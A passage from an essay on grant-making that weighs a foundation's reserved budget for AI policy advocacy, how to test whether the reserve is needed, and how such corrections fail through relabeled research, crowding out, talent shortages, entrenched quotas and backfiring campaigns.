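If the judges tossed coins, ten or more would choose the reserved grant less than 2% of the time. A vote of ten also requires at least four judges from each background, so neither profession can raise the reserve by itself. In this case ten judges choose to keep the briefings, and good applicants have gone without $2.1 million, so the foundation raises the reserve to $6 million and takes the extra $2 million from its weakest ordinary grants. A single pair of grants might be unusual, so a careful foundation would repeat the comparison with the next weakest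 pair before moving that much money.

The foundation also asks its ordinary reviewers to score the reserved applications without telling them the outcome. If the scores show that these reviewers would have funded at least 90% of the reserved grants by value, the reserve is changing very little, so the foundation ends it. Otherwise, the reserve ends after three years unless the board gives written reasons to renew it.

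The September vote measures opinion, so the foundation checks the reviewers' predictions a year after making the grants. It could learn more by choosing at random among applicants with nearly equal scores, then comparing those it funded with those it didn't. Myers (2023), in *Experimentation at NIH*, complains that even the NIH has not embraced experiments on its own methods. One foundation would struggle to run a large enough test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 50%, it would need about 93 applicants in each group. With six nearly tied applicants a year, that would take 31 years, so funders would have to pool their results.

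### How corrections fail

The easiest way to fill an advocacy budget is to relabel research as advocacy. Suppose a think tank receives $400,000 from the reserve and employs five people at equal cost, but only one of them asks officials to do anything. Only $80,000 of the grant then pays for advocacy. If the whole reserve worked this way, the foundation would report spending 10% on advocacy but actually spend 2%. Staff can detect this by asking grantees whom they approached, what they asked for and what happened next, then checking a few answers with the offices concerned. A grantee that answers with a list of reports and conferences may be doing little advocacy.

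A reserve can also add less money than its size suggests, because the ordinary reviewers may start sending every advocate to it. If they used to give advocates $2.5 million a year and now give nothing, a $4 million reserve has added only $1.5 million. The foundation should compare its total spending on advocacy before and after creating the reserve. It should make the same comparison for what its grantees receive from other funders, who may also withdraw when they see that someone else is paying.

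If funding increases sharply, there may not be enough capable people to hire. At $200,000 a post, $4 million pays for 20 advocates, a quarter as many as McAleese counted in the whole field. If Coefficient reserved a tenth of $1 billion at once, it could pay for 500 advocates, more than six times his count. Salaries would probably rise before that many good advocates appeared.

The NIH's experience suggests that such a surge can do harm even when the money is welcome. Congress doubled the agency's budget between 1998 and 2003, a real increase of 66% according to *Be Careful What You Wish For* in Issues in Science and Technology. The article argues that steadier growth is generally more efficient, because costs rise sharply when people and equipment are scarce, and that it avoids disruption when growth slows. *Double research funding?* in The Scientist describes how institutions trained more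 scientists and built more laboratories, but the increases stopped in 2003 and inflation then reduced the budget's real value. A funder should worry if the weakest successful applications get worse each year, if the same few people appear on several proposals, or if grantees' wage bills grow faster than their staff.

Quotas can also continue after they are no longer needed, because the groups they fund will want to keep them and the staff who run them may agree. The ordinary reviewers' scores should show whether a quota is still needed, provided nobody tells them which applications already have money. If those reviewers now value advocacy as much as the outside panel does, advocates can compete in the ordinary process without a quota. If they still reject nearly all of it while the panel continues to prefer it, the foundation should replace some of its reviewers instead of extending the quota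 indefinitely.

A campaign that backfires may look busy and successful in its own reports. Better evidence comes from people outside it, such as congressional offices that stop accepting meetings, allies who take their names off joint letters, or opponents who quote the campaign when they raise money. The foundation could pay a neutral interviewer to telephone offices on both sides, including some that refused to meet the grantee. It should decide beforehand which findings would make it withhold the next grant, because staff who chose a campaign will find reasons to give it another year. Some hostility is normal, since effective campaigns also make enemies, but the foundation should worry if previously undecided people have moved away from the campaign's position.

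Finally, the old portfolio may have been right. The foundation would see this if its reserved grantees achieved no more than the research-trained reviewers had predicted, and if at least ten of the twelve judges preferred the ordinary grant. At least four advocacy-trained judges would then have chosen an interpretability benchmark over briefings for legislators. If both results recurred for a second year, the foundation should end the reserve and return the money to its ordinary grants, even if its staff had announced the reserve as a correction of their own bias.
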